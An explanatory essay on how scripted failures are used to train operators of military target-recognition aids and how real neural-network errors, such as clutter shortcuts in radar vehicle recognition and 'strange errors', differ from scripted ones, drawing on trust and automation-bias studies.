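# Scripted failures in operator training and the real errors of learned target recognition

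## How scripted failures are used to train operators of target recognition

Learned target recognition is software, usually a neural network trained on labelled sensor images, that finds and names military objects. When used as an aid, the software points something out in the image from a drone or other sensor, and a human operator decides what it is and what to do about it. Because the aid makes mistakes, operators need some experience of them, which a simulator can provide safely. A scripted failure is a wrong or missing output that a trainer plans and the simulator produces at a chosen moment.

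Neural networks also err for reasons that a trainer may not think of. A network may have learned to recognise the ground around a vehicle (a "shortcut feature") instead of the vehicle. It may also fail on an adversarial pattern, which is designed to make it fail. It is an open question whether practice with scripted failures leaves operators unready for such errors. The answer depends partly on what a recognition aid puts on the screen and what a trainer has to do to imitate it.

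### From the sensor image to the operator's decision

Take a drone that circles high above a town while its camera films an armoured personnel carrier parked beside a row of trees. Each frame of the video reaches the software as a grid of numbers that give the brightness or colour of every pixel. The network searches the frame for regions that resemble the objects in its training images and draws a rectangle, the detection box, around each one it finds. For every box it then computes a raw score for each class of object it knows. Many networks turn these raw scores into shares that add up to one, by a formula called softmax:

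p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the raw score for class i, p_i is the share that class receives, and the sum runs over all the classes. If the raw scores are 4 for "armoured carrier", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus", the shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The software labels the box "armoured carrier" and prints 0.84 beside it as the confidence score. The operator sees the box, the label and the score. She can zoom in, switch to the infrared camera or ask another unit what it sees before she accepts the label, rejects it or leaves it undecided.

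The aid can go wrong at each of these steps. In a miss, the carrier gets no box, either because the network found nothing among the trees or because the confidence score fell below the software's threshold for displaying one. A miss is hard to notice because nothing on the screen marks the carrier. A false alarm is a box around something that is not a military object, such as a boulder or farm machinery. A wrong class is a box in the right place with the wrong label. This error may let a carrier labelled as a bus escape attention or draw fire onto a bus labelled as a carrier.

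The last error is wrong confidence, when a network's scores don't match how often its labels are right. If the scores were accurate, about 84 of every 100 boxes scored 0.84 would have the right label. Networks often depart from this, and one reason is that softmax divides confidence only among the classes on the network's list. A network whose only classes are carriers, trucks and buses will divide all its confidence among those three when it is shown a combine harvester, and one of them may get a high score.

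Reducing one of these errors increases the other. If an engineer lowers the display threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, the screen will show some carriers that the software would otherwise have hidden, but also more boulders. An operator who has practised with an aid at only one setting has therefore seen only one mix of errors, and a software update can change that mix.

### How a trainer injects a failure

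Engineers and trainers call the procedure failure injection. The trainer first chooses the event, such as a wrong class, where the aid labels a school bus as an armoured carrier. She then gives the error an apparent cause for the operator to find when he investigates, such as dust in front of the lens or a tarpaulin over half the vehicle. She can also leave the cause out, so that the aid is wrong for no visible reason. She sets the time, perhaps the thirty-fourth minute, when a radio call will compete for the operator's attention. She also sets the rate, which is the share of the aid's outputs that will be wrong over the whole session.

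The simulator then plays the script, often with no recognition model running. It builds its scene from a list of objects, so it has the type and position of every vehicle and can draw a correct box around each one. For a miss, it leaves a box out. For a false alarm, it draws a box where the list has no object. For a wrong class or confidence score, it changes the text beside the box. The operator may be unable to tell from the screen alone whether a network or a script produced what he sees.

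When failures are scripted, the trainer knows the right answer, can give twenty trainees the same event and compare how they handle it, and can fit more failures into an hour than a good aid might produce in weeks of use. The drawback is that every failure is based on someone's idea of how a recognition aid fails.

What should count as a failure depends partly on official definitions. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on weapons that select or engage targets with some degree of independence, defines "failure" in its glossary as an actual or perceived loss of intended function. Its listed causes include human error, malfunctions, software coding errors, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A trainer can easily script jamming or a decoy, but an unanticipated situation is harder because she has to anticipate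 it in order to script it.

### The Army study of 22 drone operators

*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in Alabama, describes the use of this procedure in target recognition with working military operators. The researchers wanted a reliable way to raise or lower operators' trust in an aid so that later experiments could examine what else affects trust, particularly fatigue. The study was not a training course, but it shows in unusual detail how researchers script an unreliable aid and what happens when they do.

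They followed the pattern of earlier laboratory work, in which experimenters usually vary the rate of failure. Wilson and colleagues describe three such experiments, none of which used an aid that analysed images. Bagheri and Jamieson gave people several flight-related tasks at once and an aid that detected either 87.5% or 56.25% of system faults. Chavaillaz and colleagues simulated the cabin-air system of a spacecraft, with an aid that diagnosed faults correctly in 100%, 80% or 60% of cases. Wiegmann and colleagues used the same three levels for an aid that diagnosed pump failures in a waste-processing plant.

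For the Army version, the researchers used the Universal Mission Simulator, which reproduces the controls of the Shadow and Gray Eagle drones. They built a hypothetical "target identification system" from existing functions in the simulator's software, and they describe no recognition model behind it. The 22 participants were qualified drone operators with an average of about six years' experience. Each operated the camera of a simulated Gray Eagle at 10,000 feet for 60 minutes. The main mission was to search for a high-value target in an area busy with civilians. The second was to test the new aid, which would announce threat armoured personnel carriers and give a grid location for each. The operator had to look at the location and report whether a carrier was there before the alert disappeared from the screen.

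Eleven operators worked with an aid set to 90% accuracy and eleven with one set to 70%. The scenario was otherwise the same for both groups. All the aid's errors were false alarms, or alerts with no target behind them. It never missed a carrier or confused one vehicle with another. "Accuracy" therefore seems to mean the share of alerts that were genuine, which is narrower than its usual meaning. If there had been twenty alerts in the hour, for example, two would have been false with the better aid and six with the worse one.

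The difference in reliability had little effect on the researchers' main measures of trust. The groups did not differ significantly on two standard questionnaires, the Checklist of Trust between People and Automation (p = .77) and the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire (p = .82). The t value of 3.0 printed with the first result is inconsistent with a p of .77 in a sample of this size and looks like a misprint for 0.30. Wilson and colleagues had expected a large effect, about one standard deviation, based on earlier work, but found less than a fifth of that. They had also planned for 34 participants, but the pandemic cut recruitment short.

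The groups did differ on some individual questions. Operators with the 90% aid agreed more strongly that the system "analyzes problems consistently" (by 0.91 points) and that they believed the system over themselves when uncertain (by 1.36 points). Both tests were one-sided at the 5% level. The operators probably noticed that one aid was less consistent, even though their overall trust scores did not reflect this. The researchers also grouped operators by self-reported fatigue. The trust gap between the two aids was 5.02 points among the most tired and 0.41 among the least tired. Every session took place in the evening, mostly after a duty day of twelve hours or more. But the 22 operators were spread over six combinations of aid and fatigue, so a few individuals could have produced this pattern, and it is better treated as a reason for a larger study than as a finding.

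The more important gap for training is in the behavioural data. The researchers recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggestions but published only questionnaire scores, so readers cannot tell whether the group with the worse aid checked its alerts more carefully. The briefing had also told everyone to verify the alerts, so the researchers had little chance to observe operators deciding for themselves that a check was unnecessary. The study does show trainers that a 30% failure rate will not necessarily leave operators trusting the aid less than a 10% rate would.

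### What the practice should teach

Trainers inject failures to teach operators that the aid can fail, when to check it, and what to do after finding an error. A lecture could teach the first lesson. Learning when to check is harder because checking takes attention away from other tasks. In the Army scenario, an operator who turns the camera to a reported carrier stops watching the street where the high-value target may be walking. Operators who slowly check every report will fail in the main mission, but if they check none, they will report carriers that do not exist. After finding an error, they also need to know, for instance, which second sensor to consult, whom to tell, and whether to keep using the aid for the rest of the flight.

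Research on automation uses "misuse" for relying on an aid more than it deserves and "disuse" for rejecting an aid that would have helped. Wilson and colleagues describe disuse among Army drone crews, some of whom turn down the Shadow's highly reliable automatic landing and land manually, which involves a long checklist and more room for human error. A course that taught only suspicion could likewise lead operators to reject target recognition when it would help.

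Two terms, complacency and automation bias, describe misuse more exactly. Complacency is checking an automated aid less than its reliability warrants. It concerns how a person samples information, so an operator can be complacent even while the aid makes no mistakes. Automation bias appears in the operator's decisions, as errors of commission or omission. In a commission error, the operator follows the aid's wrong advice, such as by reporting a carrier because the aid had marked one, when a closer look would have shown a bus. In an omission error, the operator fails to notice something because the aid did not report it. The aid in the Army study raised false alarms but never missed a carrier, so it could have led to commission errors but not to omission errors involving carriers.

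Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, follow the psychologist Kathleen Mosier in attributing automation bias to people letting a decision aid replace their own vigilant search for information. Citing earlier reviews, they add that the bias has persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify. In a simulated ground-attack mission, they had 37 French student military pilots and 37 operational pilots choose between information from a human adviser and information from an AI-based aid, with the reliability of each fixed beforehand at 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. When the two were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, and the operational pilots did so more strongly. This is a reason not to assume that every military operator arrives in the simulator too trusting of automation, though it does not contradict Mosier's account, since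 choosing between two advisers is a different task from choosing between an aid and one's own eyes.

In both of these military experiments, the aid's unreliability is expressed as a percentage, which measures how often the aid errs but not what kind of errors it makes. Two recognition aids can each be right nine times in ten, yet one may confuse a carrier with a similar truck at long range while the other calls a carrier in plain view a fishing boat. Philosophers of machine learning have introduced the term "strange error" for mistakes like the fishing boat. A strange error must result from a feature of the input, or a change to it, that people either do not notice or think irrelevant to the task. It must also look radically wrong to anyone who knows the right answer. Confusing two vehicles in thick dust meets neither condition, because everyone can see the dust and the vehicles look alike.

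The second condition requires a long list of possible answers. A network that chooses among dozens of types has much more scope to be radically wrong than one that outputs only "vehicle" or "no vehicle". Under the definition, either an adversarial pattern or an ordinary scene that nobody tampered with can cause a strange error.

The first condition causes trainers the most difficulty. A trainer can easily make the simulator display "fishing boat" beside the carrier, but it is harder to link that absurd label to the feature that triggers it, because that feature is by definition one that people overlook or dismiss. Without the link, the operator may learn that absurd labels occur but gets no practice in the situations that produce them. An operator who looks at the vehicle for herself can easily catch a radically wrong label, and Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Madhavan and Wiegmann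 in which trust suffers when an aid fails on a target that the operator finds easy. But nothing in the scene prompts her to look, as dust or distance might, so an operator who has learned to check when conditions are bad could let such a label pass on a clear day.

### What real courses inject

Official policy requires operators to be trained but does not specify which errors a course must show. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive requires the military services to certify that operators have training in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The services must also review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand how the system's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including under enemy action. The directive covers recognition aids as well as fully autonomous weapons, because it applies to armed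 systems in which software only cues possible targets and a person chooses among them. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how he would contain the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

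The experiments do not show which failures instructors use in actual courses. The Army laboratory built its aid for research on trust, and the French pilots were also taking part in an experiment. Doctrine does not show what a course teaches either, and the latest US version is not public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, based on Bloomberg reporting, reports that the US military approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, and that the most recent public edition dates from 2018. The common picture of scripted failures as plausible and easily explained events therefore comes mainly from laboratory aids and other simulators, and some targeting courses may already show their students odder errors.

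## Three views on training with scripted failures

There are at least three views on what operators can learn from failures in training. The first is that varied, unannounced scripted failures are enough, because they build a habit of checking that works whatever caused the error. The second is that operators need to study the errors their own recognition model makes, because scripted failures give them a false idea of when the model fails. The third and most pessimistic is that no exposure to failures in training can prepare anyone for an error nobody could have anticipated.

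Almost none of the researchers behind these views wrote about weapon operators. The case for scripted failures comes mainly from experiments on process control and flight, the case for studying the model's own errors comes from work on users of language models, and the pessimistic case comes from the philosophy of medical AI. Applying their work to target recognition goes beyond what most of them claimed.

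### Scripts as practice in checking

Suppose the aid labels a school bus as an armoured carrier. The cause might be dust on the lens, the ground under the bus or a pattern painted on its roof. An operator who zooms in and sees rows of passenger windows will reject the label without needing to know why it was wrong. If the skill that matters is looking closely, a trainer can teach it with any failure that operators can catch that way, even one that no network would produce.

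In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people need to experience such failures or whether a warning is enough. Their 2008 experiment used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the last four minutes, though each reading disappeared after ten seconds. The researchers warned all 23 engineering students in the analysis that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also failed during training, giving no alarm for two of ten faults.

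In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The groups were small, so this means roughly eight people in ten against two in eleven, but the difference was statistically significant. The students who had experienced misses also checked the readings more often, about 19 times a minute against 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the gap in failure rates had almost closed, at 22% against 18%. The warned students had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others learned in training, but a weapon operator who learned that way might already have fired on the wrong vehicle.

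Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function that the aid performs. For the last fault of their test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the participants ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. Practice with missed faults had made people watch for missed faults without making them more suspicious of a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, practice with wrong diagnoses made people verify diagnoses more thoroughly, but they monitored the system no more closely while the aid was silent. Applying the recommendation to target recognition would mean scripting misses and wrong labels as well as the false alarms that the Army researchers used.

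A trainer can easily meet that condition. The case for scripts would be weaker if practice also helped only with errors from the cause practiced, so that operators who learned to catch a wrong label in dust did not look for one on a clear day. The spacecraft experiment did not compare causes in this way.

Scripted failures must also be unannounced. A trainee who knows that the aid will fail in the thirty-fourth minute practises responding to the failure but not noticing it. Researchers on airline pilot training similarly argue for varying the kind, timing and surroundings of malfunctions, because predictable drills prepare pilots mainly for predictable tests. A trainer could script one wrong label in dust and the next in clear light, where it has no apparent cause, and run some sessions with no failures.

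Instructors can also use scripts to certify operators, because every trainee can face the same event. A simulator could replay a real error to every trainee too, but an instructor could not easily change one part of the recording and keep the rest. With a script, she can show the same missed carrier with and without a competing radio call and find out whether the distraction changes how trainees respond. A script also remains usable after a software update, whereas an updated model may no longer make the old one's errors.

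Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the US Army's leadership centre at Fort Leavenworth, comes close to this view in the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know*. He argues that units should prepare for AI that is unavailable, manipulated or wrong, much as they practise with map and compass in case they lose GPS. He does not discuss how to script failures, and he wants the Army to gather its own evidence by studying how soldiers use AI under fatigue and stress at its combat training centres. His comparison with GPS partly supports the case for scripts, because a soldier with a compass can navigate without knowing why the signal disappeared. But a soldier will usually notice a blank GPS screen, whereas a wrong label looks like a right one, so operators need practice in noticing the failure as well as in working without the aid.

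Some evidence links general education in AI to better checking. Defense One (2026) reports a study in which West Point cadets were less than half as likely as the general public to trust a mistaken chatbot. The academy had made the relationship between humans and machines a special focus of its 2024-25 school year. But cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the comparison does not show that their courses caused the result, and the study did not test practice with failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. A course could still be worthwhile if it made the bias less frequent.

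### Practice on the model's own errors

The main reason to train operators on recorded errors is that most of them don't have time to check every output, so they need to know where the aid is weak. A recorded error is a wrong output that the recognition model itself produced on real or rendered sensor data, and that a trainer saves and replays.

Suppose an aid raises 100 alerts in a shift, ten of them wrong, and the operator can check twenty. If scripts have taught her to check when there is dust, but dust does not affect this network's error rate, her twenty checks will find two errors on average. If seven of the ten errors fall among twenty alerts of a kind she could have learned to recognise, such as vehicles on railway wagons, checking those twenty instead would find seven.

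A trainer who relies on intuition will tend to script failures in cases where people find recognition hard, but networks may fail in other cases. Stadelmann, in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, which deals partly with military uses, traces this to the way a network learns. Training fits a mathematical function to a finite set of examples, like drawing a curve through eleven points on a graph. Where the points are close together, the curve can't vary much. In a wide gap between two points, it can be far from the correct values, and the model will still give an answer, typically with confidence. A carrier chained to a railway wagon may fall into such a gap if no training image resembled it, although any soldier would recognise it at once. An operator trained only on scripted failures caused by dust and distance would have no particular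 reason to check the network's label for that carrier.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method for teaching people where a language model is weak. People who see a model compose a poem may wrongly assume that it can also do simple arithmetic. An operator who has seen an aid find a carrier half hidden by trees could make a similar mistake and assume that the aid will never miss one in the open.

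In this method, engineers first test the model on examples with known answers and separate those it got right from those it got wrong. A program then looks for features shared by the examples the model got wrong and describes them in words. The descriptions become guidelines, such as a warning not to use the model for linear equations in one variable, and users practise applying them to sample questions. Finally, researchers test whether the users have become better at deciding when to rely on the model.

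Users can remember only a few guidelines, so Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing which patterns of error to teach:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct answers that fit the pattern

Suppose a recognition model makes 100 errors on 1,000 test images. Sixty of the images show vehicles on railway wagons, and the model gets 30 of those wrong. This pattern has a coverage of 0.3 and an error ratio of 1, so it is a good candidate for teaching. If the model is wrong on 70 of 800 images of vehicles in daylight, that pattern has a coverage of 0.7 but an error ratio below 0.1, and the warning is too broad to be of much use. Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at an error ratio of 0.5, which means the model is wrong on at least one in three images that fit the pattern. They add that a lower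 threshold may suit fields such as medical diagnosis, where errors have serious consequences.

In their results on 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak areas above the threshold, which together contained 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had only one, with 11.2%. Both models are now old, but recognition aids could show the same pattern. Operators might have to learn a new list of weak areas after an update, and most errors might still fall outside any area worth teaching. The method has also had mixed results with users so far.

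Neither Stadelmann nor Stringham and colleagues discuss scripted failures, so the claim that scripts teach a false picture is an inference from their work. Whether the claim holds depends on how the trainer writes the scripts. A trainer who had studied the model's errors could write scripts that imitate them, and her trainees might learn much the same from these scripts as from recordings.

### Errors that nobody can anticipate

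Even a large library of recorded errors contains only past ones. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023), which introduced the term "strange error", argues that some future errors are practically impossible to anticipate. If so, a trainer cannot deliberately script the next strange error, and her library may contain nothing like it. The article is about medical AI and does not discuss simulators or operator training. Its main conclusion is that the ethics of AI should not be organised around the goal of trustworthiness. It also argues that people may not be culpable for harm from an error that nobody could have foreseen.

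The argument begins with an objection to judging a model only by how often it is right. Suppose an oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 judgements and a medical AI in 990, and the two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Under reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, the AI's answer has the stronger justification. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) discusses the same theory in connection with weapons. Reliabilism is attractive partly because people can rely on a thermometer, whose readings they can check from outside, without being able to explain how it works.

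Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply with a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger looks at photographs and identifies the ones that show cubes. He is nearly always right, and anyone watching would conclude that he knows what a cube is. Then he calls a cube in one photograph a hippopotamus. This mistake hardly changes his success rate, but it would make most people doubt that he had known what a cube was. Humphreys thinks the same applies to neural networks. Rathkopf and Heinrichs add that people can usually judge a human expert by a success rate alone, because they make similar mistakes themselves and know roughly what to expect. People have no such knowledge of a network's mistakes.

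Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that rare but serious errors are a problem for reliabilism but denies that a single one must discredit a model. He separates random errors, such as a one-off computing fault, from systematic ones, which are potentially reproducible. He also treats reliability as dependent on circumstances. A face-recognition program may work well until people start wearing masks. Its users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or engineers adapt the program, but they need not conclude that it was never reliable. This advice helps an operator when the new condition is as visible as a mask, but people overlook the conditions that trigger strange errors.

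Rathkopf and Heinrichs call that property of strange errors subtlety. They call the other property, how wrong the answer is, radicality, and they explain it by the different ways in which people and networks order the possible answers. People see elephants and hippopotamuses as similar, so someone who misjudges a photograph of an elephant will probably name another large grey animal. A network may order the answers so differently that a hippopotamus comes right after a cube. A trainer who tries to imagine how an aid might mislabel an armoured carrier will think of trucks and tractors, because they seem similar to it, and "fishing boat" may never occur to her.

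Radicality makes it hard to predict what the error will be, and subtlety makes it hard to predict when it will happen. A trainer who can predict neither has nothing specific to teach. She could tell operators to be careful at certain times if she knew when the error would happen, or to distrust a certain label if she knew which wrong label would appear.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs limit this claim. They say that anticipation is impossible in practice, though perhaps not logically impossible. They leave open whether this could change with a theory of how networks go wrong, of the kind the philosopher Cameron Buckner has called for. They also accept that many errors are not strange, and they hold developers responsible for studying those.

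*The strangest error*, a blog post from HLRS, the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, goes further and argues that no theory of strange errors is possible. It relies on Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue". An emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so the evidence alone does not show which pattern will continue. Similarly, a network learns one of many patterns that fit its training data, and there is no reason to expect another method to predict exactly the errors that result.

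This may be right about theories, but it sets a higher standard than training requires. The theory would have to predict the errors without running the network, whereas a trainer can run it. She can give it a hundred thousand images and keep the ones it gets absurdly wrong. ImageNet-A is already a collection of this kind, made from photographs that nobody had altered to fool a network. A trainer could show operators some strange errors, though she would not know whether the next one would resemble them.

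### Checking for an error of unknown form

Operators may be able to prepare for a strange error even if nobody can foresee its form. An auditor, for example, can find a mistake by re-adding a column of figures without knowing beforehand which figure is wrong. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept something similar when they say that people who know about strange errors should allow for them when assessing risk.

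The frequency of errors can also be predictable even when their form is not. Stadelmann gives the example of an inspection system that is right about 95% of image patches. If an item has thirty patches and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong patch is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%. Errors with a common cause would cluster and change that figure. Even so, an operator with thirty boxes on her screen could learn to expect a mistake among them without knowing what it would look like.

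The operator can't learn where to look first. If nothing in the scene indicates a strange error, an operator who checks a random fifth of the alerts will catch about a fifth of the strange errors among them, provided that each check reveals the truth. To catch nearly all of them, she would have to check nearly every alert. A crew that has several minutes to examine one vehicle before a strike has time to do this, but a crew searching a busy town probably doesn't. Checking alerts also wouldn't reveal a carrier that the aid had missed, since a miss produces no alert. To find one, the operator has to search parts of the scene that the aid has not marked.

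The check must also be independent of the aid. Stadelmann argues that a model gives no dependable sign of being wrong, so the person who verifies its result must be able to reach an answer without it. This is a reason to be cautious about the West Point study, where, according to Defense One, the cadets were more likely than the public to assess the chatbot's output by its own confidence indicators. That habit would not catch an error that the model makes confidently. Running the aid again on the same image may not catch it either. By Durán's reasoning, a serious error that appears twice under similar conditions is probably systematic, so an operator should not take a repeated label as confirmation.

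Operators can still miss an error when they check for themselves. Someone studying a few warm pixels on an infrared image may not know the right answer, and so may not recognize even a radically wrong one. In the spacecraft experiment, about a fifth of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to reject it. Checking still seemed to help overall. During the earlier faults, the people who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who followed it. Operators may therefore need practice in interpreting what they find as well as in looking for it.

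Strange errors cannot be foreseen, which is a strong objection to any course that claims to teach operators every situation in which an aid will fail. It is a weaker objection to teaching them to check the aid in general, although a crew may not have time to do so. In that case it may be better to restrict the aid, and Humphreys himself suggested accepting only models whose answers are never too far from the truth.

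### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement depends on whether real recognition models make different errors from the ones trainers script. If the models fail mostly when targets are obscured by dust, far away or behind trees, scripts already show operators roughly what to expect. If they often fail because of the ground under a vehicle, an unusual viewing angle or a pattern that people ignore, scripts based on trainers' intuition could teach operators to check for the wrong things.

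The difference between scripted and real errors would matter less if practising one failure helped operators handle others they had not practised. The case for scripts depends heavily on this kind of transfer between failures with different causes. Training on recorded errors also requires some transfer, since an operator will rarely meet the exact image she trained on, but she may only have to recognise another example of a familiar weakness.

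The value of training with scripted failures also depends on whether people can foresee strange errors and whether they can catch them on the screen. If experienced people can predict these errors, a good trainer could script them, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs are too pessimistic. If people can't predict them but can usually catch them, a habit of checking may be enough. If they can do neither, the pessimists are probably right that training will achieve little.

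Recorded errors may not teach operators better than scripts do. Operators might forget a long list of weak areas or apply it too rigidly, even if every item were accurate. A fair test would train one group on scripts and another on recordings, then test both on errors that neither had seen.

Finally, limits on the system might prevent more harm than any of this training. For example, software could withhold a label until a second sensor confirmed it. Such limits would appeal most to those who think nobody can anticipate strange errors, but they would make the aid less useful if they also suppressed many correct labels.

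## Errors caused by background and viewing angle

Much of the public evidence on how recognition models fail on vehicles comes from radar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from the echoes that reach a moving aircraft or satellite. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam did not reach. Radar researchers have long suspected that networks recognise some vehicles by the surrounding ground, which they call clutter. They have also measured how accuracy falls when the radar's downward angle was missing from the training images. A trainer could easily leave such errors out of a script, because they can occur even when the vehicle is whole, close and free of dust.

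### How a network learns the ground

Training rewards any cue that separates the classes. The network labels a batch of images, and the software scores each answer, often with a formula called cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(p_correct)

Here p_correct is the share that softmax gives to the right class. A share of 0.84 gives a loss of 0.17, and a share of 0.11 gives 2.2. The software then shifts the network's internal settings slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats the process with another batch. The loss doesn't depend on where in the image the evidence lies, so a patch of gravel that raises p_correct lowers the loss just as a gun turret would.

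An army might train a network to tell carriers from trucks using photographs of 500 carriers on a gravel range and 500 trucks in a meadow. Gravel is an easier cue than the shape of the hull, because it fills most of each carrier picture and looks much the same in all of them, while the hull looks different from every side. If the engineers hold back a fifth of the photographs for testing, the network will score close to 100% on them, because the carriers in the test pictures are also standing on gravel. Nobody will notice the shortcut until a truck drives onto the range and the network labels it a carrier.

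The best-known example of a shortcut, an army's tank detector that had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that contradict each other on almost every detail, finds no original report, and traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in the 1960s.

The same essay argues that a network is now unlikely to make an error as crude as measuring brightness. Engineers usually start with a network that has already learned edges and shapes from a million or more photographs, then train it on shifted, cropped and brightened copies of each image. This is a fair objection to the legend, but a network could still tell gravel from grass by texture, which most of those changes leave intact.

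### Hiding the vehicle

Researchers can measure how much the background reveals about a vehicle's class by hiding the vehicle. In a background-only test, they black out a square over the vehicle in every image, train a network on the rest, and count how often it identifies the hidden vehicle correctly. If the background held no information, a ten-class network would be right about 10% of the time. In a target-only test, they black out everything outside the square. The square must be the same size in every image, or the network could infer the vehicle's size from it.

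Most such tests have used MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the 1990s. It shows ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured carriers and a bulldozer, on flat grassland. More than half of all studies of radar target recognition still rely on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal, then labels images taken at 15 degrees. Good networks now label about 99% of these correctly.

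Researchers have doubted such scores since at least 2004. Schumacher and Rosenbach, and a year later Schumacher and Schiller, showed that several recognition methods did well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. They warned against expecting the same results in real conditions. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it still got more than 40% right. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, reviews this history and then repeats the tests with newer networks.

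In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on complete images and blacked out parts of the images only in the test. According to Shaya's summary, accuracy fell from 98% to 27% when the vehicle was blacked out, and almost as far, to 33%, when the surrounding grass (the clutter) was. The training images had no blacked-out areas, so the blacking out itself may account for some of both losses.

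Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit for a correct answer among the vehicle, its shadow and the clutter. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The rule gives each region the average amount by which it raises the network's score for the right class, over every order in which the regions could be added to an empty image. With three regions, the clutter's value is:

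φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)]

C stands for clutter, V for vehicle and S for shadow, and v is the score when the network is given only the regions in brackets. Clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit in the eight networks that Li and colleagues compared, and more than the vehicle in four of them. An engineer who chose the network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, would have chosen the one that used clutter most.

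It may seem odd that grass can identify a tank when every vehicle stood on grass. But tall, wet or dense grass returns a different echo from short, dry or sparse grass, and the researchers found that the contrast between vehicle and ground differed from class to class. They measured it as a ratio in decibels:

ratio = 20 log₁₀(mean brightness of vehicle / mean brightness of clutter)

A vehicle four times as bright as the grass has a ratio of 12 decibels, and one three times as bright has a ratio of 9.5. Each class had a similar ratio in the training and test images, so a network could use the ratio to help identify the class in both. When Li and colleagues adjusted the brightness of the clutter to remove the differences between classes, the clutter accounted for a smaller share of the networks' decisions, but the larger networks still used its texture.

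A network may also use the ground without needing it. According to Shaya's summary, Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR relied on clutter for six of the ten classes, yet the vehicles alone were enough for 97.2%. Not every study has found such reliance. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a conference paper, used three methods that mark the influential parts of an image and concluded that its network relied on the vehicle. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), Dong, Han and colleagues found that two common networks became less accurate as the images included more ground. These results are compatible with the others if the ground is one of several cues in MSTAR and networks weight those cues differently.

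The shortcut does harm if accuracy falls when the background changes. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, cut the vehicles out of MSTAR images and pasted them onto clutter from elsewhere, such as roads, car parks and trees. Shaya cites their finding that accuracy falls to 50–60% when the test images have new clutter.

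### New data and the same shortcut

All of these studies used MSTAR, so the problem might have been specific to that old collection. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR partly to replace it. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian car, bus, truck and special vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Shaya ran the background-only and target-only tests on both collections, mainly with ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network first trained on photographs. Every figure is the mean of three training runs with different random starts.

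| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
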